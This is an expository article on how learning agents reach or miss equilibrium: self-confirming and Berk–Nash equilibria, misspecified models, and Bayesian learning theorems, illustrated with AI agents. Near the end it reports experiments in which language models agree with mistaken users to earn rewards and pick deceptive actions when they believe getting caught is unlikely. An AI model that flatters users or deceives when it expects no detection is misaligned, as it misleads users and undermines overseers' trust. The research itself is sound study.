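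In 1993, Levine and Fudenberg claimed a broader result, that consistent self-confirming equilibria guarantee a Nash outcome under certain conditions on beliefs. They called a self-confirming equilibrium consistent if each player is also right about situations that could arise if the others deviated but that player did not. In *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Kamada (2010) disproved the claim with a counterexample and proved a replacement theorem that requires a stricter condition, strong consistency. Self-confirming equilibria in games with observed deviators always satisfy this condition, so the original result still holds for those games.

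The requirement of a single belief behind each strategy matters when many agents fill the same role. Suppose many separately trained agents each dispatch one truck, and the north road now offers a different job that needs only one truck. North pays 4 if the bridge is open and −6 if it is closed, and south pays 2 as before. Agents that put the probability of an open bridge above 0.8 go north, find it open and keep going. Agents that put it below 0.8 go south and never learn whether the bridge is open. Each group's beliefs fit everything it sees, so both habits can persist indefinitely. Theorists call this a heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium. It allows additional departures from Nash outcomes, which, according to Fudenberg and Levine, seem to occur in laboratory experiments with people.

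### A hidden fact can take the place of the third player

The result for two players doesn't carry over to a game with a hidden fact, because the construction can change a player's strategy but not a fact such as the state of a bridge. Dekel and colleagues (2004) give an example that can be read as a choice between suppliers. Two agents each order from supplier A or supplier B, one of which is better. Each agent gets 1 if both choose the better supplier, −1 if both choose the worse one, and 0 if they choose differently.

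The first agent is certain that A is better, and the second is certain that B is. Each therefore expects to do best by choosing its favourite, whatever the other does, so they choose differently and both get 0, as they expected. Each sees the other's choice and its own payoff in every round, but neither ever sees a reason to change its mind.

If A really is better, the second agent could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the true game, even though there are only two players and every action is visible. A shared belief could support it only if both agents gave A a probability of exactly one half, which would make them indifferent between all their options. Any other shared belief, even a false one, would lead them to choose the same supplier. In this conflicting-belief equilibrium, the disagreement itself makes the agents worse off, unlike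 in the original bridge example, where they could still be stuck on the south road after they agreed.

Agents can also agree on the facts and be wrong about each other. In another of the paper's examples, one player privately learns a number each round, which is +1 two times in three and −1 otherwise. It earns its action multiplied by the number, so it always plays that number. The second player earns the product of the number and both actions. Because the first player's action always equals the number, the two multiply to 1, and the second player should play +1 every time.

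Suppose the second player sees only the first player's actions. It knows the true odds of the number, but it conjectures that the first player plays +1 when the number is −1 and chooses at random when the number is +1. If so, the first player should play +1 with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which matches what the second player sees. The conjecture also makes −1 look like the better choice, with an expected payoff of 1/3, so the second player plays −1 every round and gets a payoff of −1 each time. It would notice the error at once if it could see its own payoff, but an agent whose results arrive late or go to someone else might not.

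### Why Nash equilibrium with different priors is hard to learn

Economists sometimes study Nash equilibrium among players whose priors differ. Each player then knows everyone's strategy, meaning what they would do with each piece of private information, but the players disagree about how likely each piece of information is. Dekel and colleagues argue that learning would rarely produce such an equilibrium, though it seems a natural description of agents that have learned to predict one another without agreeing on the facts. Players need informative signals to learn the others' strategies, and from signals informative enough for that, they will usually also learn the facts they disagree about.

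In each round of their example, a player sees whether a condition is L or R and earns 1 for choosing the matching action, l or r. The two conditions are equally likely. Two onlookers can each take a safe payoff of 3/4 or place a bet. The first onlooker's bet pays 1 if the player chooses l, the second's pays 1 if the player chooses r, and a losing bet pays nothing. The first onlooker's prior gives L a probability of 0.9, and the second's gives it 0.1.

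Both onlookers know that the player will match the condition. Each expects a bet to pay 0.9 on average, more than the safe 3/4, so both bet. This is a Nash equilibrium with different priors. But the bets pay 0.5 on average, since exactly one onlooker wins each round. If the onlookers can see the player's choices, they will find that l and r come up equally often, and both will switch to the safe 3/4. Their learning therefore can't end at this equilibrium.

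If the onlookers see nothing, they can go on betting. But then almost any other behaviour could also last, and it is hard to explain how they learned the player's strategy. The supplier example is a special case where Nash equilibria with particular differing priors coincide with self-confirming equilibria that have the same beliefs. In that example, each agent's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does, so it doesn't matter whether the agents have learned each other's strategies.

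More generally, Dekel and colleagues prove that self-confirming equilibria reduce to Nash equilibria with the correct prior in two cases. In one, players see their own payoffs, and no two combinations of actions and facts give the same payoff. In the other, players see all actions, and each player's payoff depends only on those actions and its own private information. The trucks example fits neither case, because South yields a payoff of 2 in every circumstance, and the state of the bridge matters to both agents but is not private information of either.

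Dekel and colleagues are sympathetic to models without a common prior, and object only to combining different priors with Nash equilibrium by default. They also consider whether players could reach equilibrium by reasoning instead of learning, but find this a weak justification, because equilibria can be hard to compute and players may not be able to work out by reasoning which of several to expect. Self-confirming equilibrium is the safer starting point for agents that learn from repeated play, because it allows lasting disagreement only where that disagreement is consistent with what the agents themselves observe.

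### What a test costs and who learns from it

An agent can escape a false belief by experimenting, which in this literature means taking an action that its current beliefs don't favour in order to check those beliefs. Suppose the second agent in the supplier example is 95 per cent sure, not certain, that B is better. Trying A for one round has an expected payoff of 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.9, compared with 0 from choosing B. If A turns out to be better, the agent gains 1 in every later round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) in total. The trial is worthwhile if

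0.05 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.9,

which means that δ must be at least 18/19, or about 0.95. A less patient agent keeps its false belief, and so does an agent that is certain, however patient it is.

For the trucks, even a test may not reveal whether the bridge is open. Going north alone yields a payoff of −6 either way, so an agent that sees only payoffs and the other truck's road learns nothing about the bridge from going north alone, however often it does so. Its truck would have to report whether it got across. An agent that knew the bridge was open would still have to expect the other to go north before going there was worthwhile.

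Fudenberg and Levine explain that play can't stay at a non-Nash outcome if players try every action infinitely often in every situation that arises on the path of play. They had shown earlier that agents that simply maximise expected payoff will experiment enough to rule out non-Nash outcomes if they are patient enough. In the game with players 1, 2 and 3, experiments by either player 1 or player 2 can inform both. If player 2 leaves and player 3 chooses L, player 1 also sees that choice and knows that player 3 couldn't tell which of them had left. Whatever player 3's true habits are, enough trials will show at least one of the two that it should leave.

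Some false beliefs survive even among patient agents. Suppose every player experiments with probability 1/t in round t. A player who moves every round will experiment about 7.5 times on average in the first thousand rounds, and the total grows without limit. A player who moves only when somebody else experiments will experiment in round t with probability 1/t², which adds up to only about 1.6 times on average, however long play continues. That player also has little reason to experiment, because the situation may not come up again for a long time. Fudenberg and Levine found that beliefs about what happens two or more steps off the path of play can therefore stay false indefinitely. An AI agent, for example, might have an excellent record of predicting another agent's daily behaviour and still be wrong about how it would react to a retaliation that has never happened.

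An agent often gives up less by learning from other agents' experience than by experimenting itself. In a model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson, which Fudenberg and Levine describe, players occasionally see the results of every match in a large population, so one player's experiment can eventually teach everyone. Similarly, the agents that stay south because they doubt the bridge would learn the truth if they could read the logs of those that cross it. They would need no referee, but they would have to trust the logs and accept that the logs are about the same bridge.

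Dekel and colleagues show why that last condition matters with a one-player example. On half of all days the player is "brave" and gains by going in whatever the circumstances, so it goes in and learns what they are. On the other days it is "timid", and going in yields 2 or −1 with equal probability, depending on the circumstances, while staying out yields 0. If the player assumes that the circumstances are unrelated to its mood, it infers from its brave days that going in is worth 0.5 on average on timid days, so it goes in then too. But if it believes that the circumstances are always bad on timid days, it stays out on those days, and the evidence from its brave days has no bearing on that belief.

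### Evidence that fits two models equally well

More data corrects a false belief only if the data would have looked different had the belief been true. Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when several versions of it predict the same observations. Fudenberg and Levine mention work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which rational agents see the same infinite series of signals but interpret them differently. The agents end up agreeing on how often each signal occurs while still disagreeing about the fact behind the signals.

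Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, gives an example in which one AI agent bargains with another. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share s of a pot worth 1. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − s. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The proposer has seen the responder refuse low offers and has two explanations. The responder may dislike unfairness for its own sake, or it may be building a reputation for toughness to get better offers later.

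Clifton's model counts offers below 0.4 as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer of s is worth s − F to the responder, where F measures its dislike of unfair treatment. Refusing is worth I, the future benefit it expects from its reputation. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if s is greater than F + I. The values of (F, I) are (0.15, 0.05) in the fairness model and (0.05, 0.15) in the reputation model. Both pairs add up to 0.2, so both models predict that the responder will refuse offers below 0.2 and accept those above it. Every past observation is equally probable under either model, so the proposer's probabilities for the two models never change.

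The proposer now faces the responder in a game that both know to be the last. Reputation no longer matters, and the responder's decision depends on F alone. If it accepts whenever it is indifferent, the fairness model predicts that it will take 0.15 or more, and the reputation model predicts that it will take 0.05 or more. Suppose the fairness model is true, but the proposer's prior gives 0.9 to the reputation model. Its expected payoffs are then

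- from offering 0.05: 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855;
- from offering 0.15: 0.85 × 1 = 0.85.

The proposer offers 0.05, the responder refuses, and both get nothing. The result is the same whether the proposer has seen ten earlier games or ten million.

A small change in the prior would change the offer in this example. A proposer that was 89 per cent sure of the reputation model would offer 0.15 and keep 0.85, and Clifton acknowledges choosing a prior that favours a bad outcome. But whatever the exact numbers, past data can't move the prior in either direction, so the proposer's decision depends on beliefs it had before it saw any evidence. Clifton suggests that designers could choose agents' priors about one another more carefully, and that agents could take account of all the models that fit the data. The second suggestion wouldn't have helped this proposer, which already considered both models and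 weighed them correctly by its own prior.

Clifton also expects the problem to be worse among strategic agents than in ordinary statistics. There are more models to consider, since each agent may be modelling the others' models of itself, and an agent may deliberately act to hide its motives. For example, a responder that cares only about its reputation has an incentive to act as if it cares about fairness.

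The failed offer isn't a self-confirming equilibrium, because the refusal surprises the proposer. If the proposer and responder had more deals to make under the same conditions, the proposer would know after one refusal that the fairness model was right. Years of successful prediction had given it no warning, because the two models had made the same predictions until the one game where the difference mattered. When a single refusal means a lost contract or the start of a conflict, the proposer may learn which model is right too late for it to help.

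## Agents whose models cannot represent the truth

Clifton's proposer would have learned the right model from a single refusal, because that model was already among the ones it considered. An agent that gives the truth a prior probability of zero can't learn it this way, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any such factor is still zero.

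Suppose two agents work together, and their joint output is the sum of their abilities and a shared condition θ that neither can see. Each agent's true ability is 1 and θ is 3, so output is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The first agent is certain that its own ability is 2, so it subtracts 2 for itself and 1 for its partner and infers that θ = 2. The second agent is right about both abilities and infers that θ = 3. Both correctly predict an output of 5 for the next day. More data of the same kind makes each agent more confident in its own estimate of θ, and the two estimates remain different.

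Economists call an agent misspecified if the truth lies outside the set of models it can consider. The first agent can consider any value of θ, but it always assumes its own ability is 2. It still learns from data which of its wrong models fits best.

### What "best" means

The usual measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(y) is the true probability of an outcome y and M(y) is the probability that a model gives it, the divergence is

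D(P ‖ M) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y) / M(y)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of an outcome's true log-probability minus the log-probability the model gives it, with each outcome weighted by its true probability. It is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

Suppose a dispatch agent sees the bridge every morning. The bridge is open 30 per cent of the time, but the agent's two models put the figure at 10 per cent and 60 per cent. Their divergences from the truth are about 0.154 and 0.184, so the 10 per cent model is the better fit. Starting from even odds, the agent will typically favour that model by 20 to 1 after a hundred mornings, and by more than ten trillion to 1 after a thousand. By then it is practically certain of the 10 per cent model, even though the bridge is open three times as often as that model predicts. In 1966 the statistician Robert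 Berk proved the general result that, under broad conditions, Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the models with the smallest divergence from the truth.

### When a wrong estimate changes the data

Berk's result takes the data as given, but an agent that acts on its estimate changes what it will see next. Murooka and Yamamoto (2023), in *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability*, study this with two producers that share an environment. In each period, producer i chooses a production level xᵢ between 0 and 1, and both producers then see the quality of the environment,

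y = a − θ(x₁ + x₂) + ε.

Here a is the quality without any production, θ is the damage per unit produced, and ε is random noise with mean zero. Producer i's payoff is y + xᵢ − xᵢ²/2, so its best choice is xᵢ = 1 − θ, with θ set to the value it expects. The true θ is 0.8, but both producers know only that it lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

One producer knows a. The other, the optimist, is certain that a is higher than it really is, say by 0.0175. If both begin with an estimate of 0.8, each produces 0.2 and the average quality is a − 0.32. The optimist expected better. It can't revise a, so it explains the shortfall by raising its estimate of θ to about 0.844, and it cuts production to about 0.156. The same error of 0.0175 is now spread over less production, so the damage per unit looks higher still. The estimate rises to about 0.849 and eventually stops at 0.85, with production at 0.15. (These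 steps use only the latest data. An agent that weighs all its past data gets to the same place more slowly.)

At that point the optimist predicts an average quality of a + 0.0175 − 0.85 × 0.35, or a − 0.28. The true average, a − 0.8 × 0.35, is also a − 0.28, so the optimist's two errors cancel. Overrating the environment has made the optimist more cautious than its accurate partner, which still produces 0.2. This caution lowers the optimist's payoff by 0.00125 a period and raises its partner's by 0.04.

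The errors cancel only at this level of production. If the optimist went back to producing 0.2, quality would be slightly better than it predicted, and no single value of θ would fit both levels. The optimist could therefore learn from experiments that its model was wrong, but not which assumption to give up.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The optimist's resting point is an example of a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined in 2016. Let Mᵢ be the set of models that player i can entertain. Let P(·|a) be the true probabilities of what player i will see after a combination of actions a, and m(·|a) the probabilities under a model m. Strategies σ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every player i has a belief μᵢ over Mᵢ for which two conditions hold:

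- player i's strategy is a best response to μᵢ;
- μᵢ gives positive probability only to models m in Mᵢ that minimise Σ σ(a) D(P(·|a) ‖ m(·|a)), the average divergence when everyone plays σ.

If every player's set contains the truth, the smallest possible divergence is zero, and the second condition requires beliefs to match whatever the players observe. Self-confirming equilibrium has the same requirement, so it allows false beliefs only about what nobody sees. A player whose set excludes the truth can also have false beliefs in a Berk–Nash equilibrium about things they observe regularly.

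Agents may have misspecified models of one another. In *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026), each agent on a network uses a simplified formula for the combined influence of its neighbours, which it fits by minimising squared error. In equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its fitted formula, and that formula is still the best fit to the actions that result.

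Esponda and Pouzo showed, roughly, that if play settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't guarantee that it will settle down. Murooka and Yamamoto cite a 2021 result by Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto that a single agent's beliefs converge if, for every mix of actions it might take, exactly one model fits best and that model isn't at the edge of the range. The result doesn't guarantee that the agent's actions converge.

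An agent whose beliefs converge may still never settle on one action. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the error. The system assumes that the rates at which the two responses earn a reward add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that both rates are actually 30 per cent. If the system starts by agreeing, it will infer that corrections succeed 70 per cent of the time and switch to those. After enough failed corrections, it will infer the opposite and switch back. If it weighs all its past results, its estimates of both rates approach 50 per cent, where the two responses look equally good and it keeps switching between them. If both responses succeed more than half the time, whichever one the system has been using looks better, so it can go on agreeing at a success rate of 70 per cent when corrections would succeed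 90 per cent of the time.

A later theorem by Esponda and Pouzo, which Xu and colleagues use, limits which actions an agent can keep returning to when play never settles. Each must be a best response to some model that best fits the data such actions produce. In the example where both responses usually fail, agreeing and correcting both meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't rule out either.

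The theory also often leaves open which of several equilibria the agents will reach. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Fudenberg and colleagues that narrows the possibilities by showing that a stable resting point must be a strict Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent expects any other action to be worse. The 2026 paper also studies Thompson sampling, a learning rule under which an agent picks a model at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns to its models, and acts as if that model were true. In a case with two strict equilibria, the probability that an agent using this rule ends at each one can be calculated in advance.

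Most of this work takes the misspecification as given, as *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) points out, so it doesn't explain why an agent has one set of models and not another. Even when the set is known, the equilibria can be hard to find. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) describes their computation as largely unexplored.

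### Being wrong about the other agent's view

The optimist overrates a, and Murooka and Yamamoto first assume that the two producers' different views of a are common knowledge. The accurate producer then learns the true θ, and the optimist's estimate of θ converges with probability one to its resting point. The final error is small if the optimism is small. An optimist that overrated a by 0.0039 instead of 0.0175 would eventually estimate θ at 0.81.

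They then make the producers unaware that they disagree about a. Each is certain that the other shares its view of a, that the other is certain of the same thing, and so on. The accurate producer now has a false belief too, because it is right about a but wrong about the optimist's view of a. In effect, each producer plays its own version of the game, as in a hypergame.

The model also assumes that the producers start with the same prior, under which all values of θ between 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely, and update by Bayes' rule. They see the quality of the environment but not each other's production. Each cares only about its payoff in the current period, although Murooka and Yamamoto find the same long-run behaviour among forward-looking players under an additional assumption, at least when the optimism is common knowledge. Each producer works out what a partner who shared its views would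 do, assumes its real partner does that, and doesn't learn about the partner from experience.

With no optimism, both producers learn the true θ. But if the optimist overrates a by any sufficiently small amount, then with probability one their estimates do not settle near the truth, and one producer becomes certain that θ is 0.7 while the other becomes certain that it is 0.9.

To see why, suppose that the accurate producer estimates the damage per unit at 0.81 and the optimist estimates it at 0.79, and ignore the tiny error about a. The accurate producer makes 0.19 and assumes that the optimist does the same, for a total of 0.38. But the optimist makes 0.21, so the true total is 0.40 and the damage is 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The accurate producer therefore infers damage of 0.32/0.38 per unit, or about 0.84. The optimist assumes a total of 0.42 and infers 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. Both estimates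 move further from the truth, and the wider gap makes the next error larger.

If both producers have the same view of a, this process never starts. They begin with the same prior and interpret the same data in the same way, so their estimates always match. Even a little optimism makes them interpret the noise slightly differently, and eventually their estimates differ.

At the extremes, one producer makes 0.1 and the other 0.3. Total production is 0.4, the same as if both knew the truth, so anyone who measured only the environment would find nothing unusual. But compared with that case, the producer that ends at 0.9 loses 0.085 a period and the other gains 0.075.

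Both producers are also surprised in every period. The producer at 0.9 expects damage of 0.18 but sees an average of 0.32, which it could explain only with a θ of 1.6. Its models go no higher than 0.9, so it stays there. The other expects 0.42 and would need a θ of about 0.53 to explain the same average, but its models go no lower than 0.7. The two-truck disagreements in the previous section lasted because no evidence reached the agents. Here evidence arrives constantly, but neither producer has a model that can explain it. If they could see each other's production, each would immediately have reason to doubt that the other shared its view.

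Unawareness doesn't always have this effect. Murooka and Yamamoto show that, at least in symmetric games with slight misspecification, estimates keep moving away from the truth only if θ and an agent's estimate of θ push the outcome in opposite directions. Their condition amounts to requiring that the estimate's effect, through that agent's own action, be more than half as large as the direct effect of θ. Near the truth in the example, raising θ by 0.01 lowers quality by 0.004, while raising one producer's estimate by 0.01 leads that producer to cut production enough to improve quality by 0.008, so the ratio is 2, well above one half.

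In one of their teamwork examples, output is a − θ(1/(x₁ + x₂) − ½) plus noise, where xᵢ is agent i's effort. The ratio is about 0.8, so slight overconfidence again prevents correct learning. If output is instead a + (1 − θ)(x₁ + x₂) plus noise, a higher θ lowers output directly, and a higher estimate of θ lowers it further by discouraging effort. Because the two effects have the same sign, the estimates settle instead of moving to the extremes.

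Murooka and Yamamoto's producers get a fresh signal about the facts in every period, and it makes their disagreement worse. Earlier work had suggested that regular feedback would protect agents from such breakdowns. In a model that Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhei Ishii published in 2020, agents learn mainly by watching one another, and a tiny error about how others interpret information can lead everyone to a false conclusion. Giving those agents a fresh signal in every period removes the problem.

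### What trained networks would have to do

Berk–Nash equilibrium would describe a trained neural network only if the network learned within a fixed set of models that excludes the truth, moved towards the best fit as data accumulated, and chose good actions given what it had learned. Its environment would also have to be stable enough for one model to remain the best fit.

The first requirement depends on more than the network's weights. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a language-model agent that keeps its beliefs about the environment in a separate world model. When a prediction fails, the agent forms a new hypothesis and tests it with controlled experiments, while the language model's weights stay frozen. After months of unexplained damage, such an agent might consider whether its partner produced more than it had assumed. If it can add that possibility to its models, the old equilibrium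 need not last.

Evidence conflicts on whether language models learn and act as the theory requires. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that we can treat them as approximately Bayesian, provided that their predictions don't rule out what happens. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) and found departures from both Bayesian updating and best response.

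In one set of games, each model played repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The researchers trained simple statistical readouts, called probes, to extract the model's estimates of hidden facts from its internal activity. Early changes in these estimates correlated fairly well with the changes Bayes' rule prescribes, but by the tenth round the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's updates also became too small. In about 95 per cent of games, the model earned less than it would have by playing the best response to its own internal estimate. The prompt required a single-letter reply, so these results may not carry over to agents that reason in writing before they act.

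Xu and colleagues tested the predictions of Berk–Nash theory more directly, on six language models that included GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each model played 50 rounds per run of the game of agreeing with or correcting a user, and saw its ten most recent results in the prompt. The models mostly gave honest answers when only honesty usually earned a reward. Results varied widely between runs when both responses usually succeeded, and the models switched responses most often when both usually failed. The theory predicts this pattern, but so does the much simpler rule of repeating a response that has just worked and changing one that hasn't. The results therefore don't show that the models held the false assumption in Xu and colleagues' theory.

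Their second experiment offered a model 10 points for an honest action. A deceptive action earned 100 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if the model was caught, so deception had the higher expected score only if the probability of being caught was below 0.45. The researchers used system prompts to set the range of probabilities that the model would consider. A model whose range ended at 0.1 deceived nearly every time, even as the true probability approached 1. A model with a range of 0.9 to 1 almost never deceived, even when there was no risk of being caught.

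The theory predicts this behavior for agents that can't represent the true risk. But here the restriction came from an instruction, and a model that ignores contrary evidence may just be following that instruction. The evidence would be stronger if a model behaved this way because of assumptions it had acquired in training.

Both experiments also tested one model at a time in an environment that didn't learn. To test Murooka and Yamamoto's result, researchers would need two models that learn from the same signal, can't see each other's actions, and each assume the other shares its view of the world.

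## When repeated play does bring agents to agree

The producers in the last section couldn't reach the truth because each had ruled it out from the start. When nobody rules out what the others are really doing, repeated play can bring beliefs together. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who begin with different beliefs about one another will then learn to predict each other, and that their play will approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem has four conditions:

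- Each player knows its own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's.
- Each player sees every action the others take.
- Each player updates by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its beliefs about the rest of the game.
- Each player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others in fact follow.

A slightly weaker version of the last condition is enough, in which each player gives a positive probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening during play.

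### How a small prior grows

Suppose both dispatch agents know that the bridge is open. The second agent gives probability 0.01 to "the first truck always goes north" and 0.99 to "the first agent flips a fair coin every morning". The first truck does always go north. Each trip is twice as likely under "always north" as under the coin, so the odds double every morning. After ten trips, the probability of "always north" is

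0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1/2)¹⁰) ≈ 0.91.

The second agent's forecast that the first truck will go north tomorrow is then 0.91 plus half of the remaining 0.09, or about 0.96. The forecast first passes the threshold of 0.8 after eight trips, so the second truck goes north from the ninth morning on. With a prior of one in a million, it would still switch after the twenty-first trip. But an agent that gave "always north" a prior of zero would keep forecasting 0.5 and stay south forever.

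The first agent may have good reason to keep crossing alone. Compared with going south, it loses 8 on each of the first eight mornings and gains 2 on every morning after that. If it correctly predicts how the second agent will respond, crossing alone is worthwhile when δ is above about 0.973.

A short calculation shows why a grain of truth is enough for accurate forecasts. Let P(h) be the true probability of a history h, and M(h) the probability that a player gave it beforehand. If the player's prior gave weight g to the others' true strategies, then M(h) is at least g × P(h), because the rest of the prior can only add to it. The logarithm of P(h)/M(h) therefore never exceeds ln(1/g). Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the player's forecast of the whole history, which equals the sum of the expected divergences of the daily forecasts:

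Σ E[D(Pₜ ‖ Mₜ)] ≤ ln(1/g).

For g = 0.01 the ceiling is about 4.6, however long play lasts. No term in the sum is negative, so the daily errors must shrink towards zero. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives the stronger result that forecasts of the entire future merge with the truth.

Players' forecasts merge only along the path that play takes. They may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody left that path, so they first reach a subjective equilibrium. We can turn this into a Nash equilibrium by changing the strategies off the path so that the others respond to each deviation exactly as the deviator expected. The same change worked earlier for two players, and it works here for any number because everybody sees who deviated.

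The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. If each dispatch agent begins nearly certain that the other will always go south, they end up at south–south.

### When the best response falls outside the prior

Critics have accepted the proof but questioned its grain-of-truth assumption. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates the difficulty with matching pennies, in which two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. In the paper's version, the prize is an ice-cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the coins show, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

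Suppose each player thinks that the other's coin shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and each begins by treating all probabilities as equally likely. If B has played heads in six of the first ten rounds, A puts the chance of heads in the next round at 7/12, or about 0.58. Unless this figure makes A exactly indifferent, A plays one side for certain. B reasons the same way, so both play heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Each prior covers every fixed probability but nothing else, and neither player is using a fixed probability, so neither prior contains a grain of truth.

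A richer prior would include strategies that switch in this way, but the players' best responses to it might again be strategies it left out. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), Nachbar generalises a 1997 result and shows that in a large class of two-player repeated games, no beliefs satisfy three conditions together. Learnability requires that a player could learn to predict any strategy in a given set. Consistency requires that the set contain best responses to the players' own beliefs. Diversity requires, roughly, that the set include simple variations on the strategies it contains.

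This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because players can have a grain of truth if their priors already give weight to the strategies the others play in some equilibrium. But the theorem then assumes some of the agreement it was meant to explain, and two separately trained agents have no obvious source for that agreement.

### Exact optimisation against accurate prediction

Foster and Young's own result doesn't depend on priors. Their players may use any learning rule, Bayesian or not, and may care about the future to any degree, as long as they learn only from observed actions. Each payoff includes a small random amount, drawn before play begins, and each player sees only the amounts in its own payoffs. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error of its forecasts for the next round goes to zero, which allows occasional mistakes.

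The theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every Nash equilibrium gives each action a positive probability, as in matching pennies. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every draw of payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other's actions and play never comes close to Nash equilibrium.

Suppose B seems to be alternating, so A expects tails next. A will play tails for certain. If B is a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Both forecasts can be right only if at least one player intends to randomise. A perfectly rational player randomises only when its options are exactly equal in value, which almost never happens. Suppose A values a match on heads at 1.03, a match on tails at 1 and either mismatch at −1. A is indifferent only if it gives heads a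 probability of exactly 200/403. A could hold only finitely many forecasts after a given number of rounds, because there are only finitely many histories of that length. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the chance that one of those forecasts exactly equals the probability that makes A indifferent is zero.

James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Players who look ahead can adopt conditional strategies, so Foster and Young need more steps. Each player can guarantee itself almost zero by tossing a fair coin in every round, and the two payoffs always add up to almost zero. So if both forecast well over a long stretch, neither can expect much more than zero. If one of them were nearly certain to play heads in some round, the other would foresee it, win that round and toss coins from then on, which would earn it more than the near-zero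 payoff it expected. So both must randomise throughout the stretch. Each must then be exactly indifferent between playing heads throughout and playing tails throughout, and this is again possible for almost no payoffs.

An observer who checks only the totals in the agents' logs could wrongly conclude that they have reached equilibrium. Under a simple rule called fictitious play, each player forecasts the other's next action from the frequencies of its past actions and picks a best response. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails then converge to those of the Nash equilibrium, although neither player ever randomises. Yet in almost every round, one player gives a substantial probability to an action that the other is certain not to take.

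Foster and Young's result depends on exact optimisation, so their players choose the better action with certainty even when the difference in value is tiny. The result might not hold for an agent that randomises between options of nearly equal value. No-regret learning also avoids the problem, because it doesn't need accurate forecasts of the other player. Language models usually sample their outputs, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

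### Games in which learning can succeed

Nachbar's learnability condition requires players to be able to learn every strategy in a set, including many that no sensible opponent would use. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that players need to be able to learn only optimal play to converge to Nash equilibrium. This much weaker condition is consistent with best response in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

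It still fails in a class that Norman calls MM* games. Each player i has a minmax payoff φᵢ, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to if it responds as well as it can to what they do. Φᵢ* is the most the player can guarantee itself if it commits openly to one action and the others then choose whatever is best for themselves. A game is MM* if Φᵢ* < φᵢ for every player.

In matching pennies with prizes of 1 and −1, a player can get 0 against the most hostile opponent, so φᵢ = 0. If the player openly commits to heads, the opponent picks the side that beats it, so Φᵢ* = −1. Matching pennies is therefore an MM* game. In the truck game with the bridge open, the other truck's most hostile move is to go south, so φᵢ = 2. If an agent openly commits to north, the other has a reason to go north too, so Φᵢ* = 4. The truck game is therefore not an MM* game, and rational agents can learn to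 play an equilibrium of it. That isn't guaranteed for agents from two rival firms when one is trying to follow the other's truck and the other is trying to shake it off, as in matching pennies.

### Agents that must predict agents like themselves

Capable agents will often meet others as capable as themselves. To have a grain of truth, each must then model the other, including the other's model of it. Even AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, can't do this when it meets another AIXI. It considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones a higher prior, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so it doesn't consider any environment that contains a second AIXI.

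In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a way round this called the reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the same device. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to output heads than tails, then output the opposite of what the answer implies. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the two outputs are equally likely, and answering "yes" half the time makes them equally likely. Researchers including Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used reflective oracles to give AIXI-like agents a set of environments that includes other agents of the same kind.

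*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work with agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Each agent has beliefs about whole "universes" that contain both itself and the other agents. The paper proves that such agents can satisfy the grain-of-truth condition while considering every computable universe. It also proves that agents that satisfy the condition converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's behaviour is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely its choices resemble the others'.

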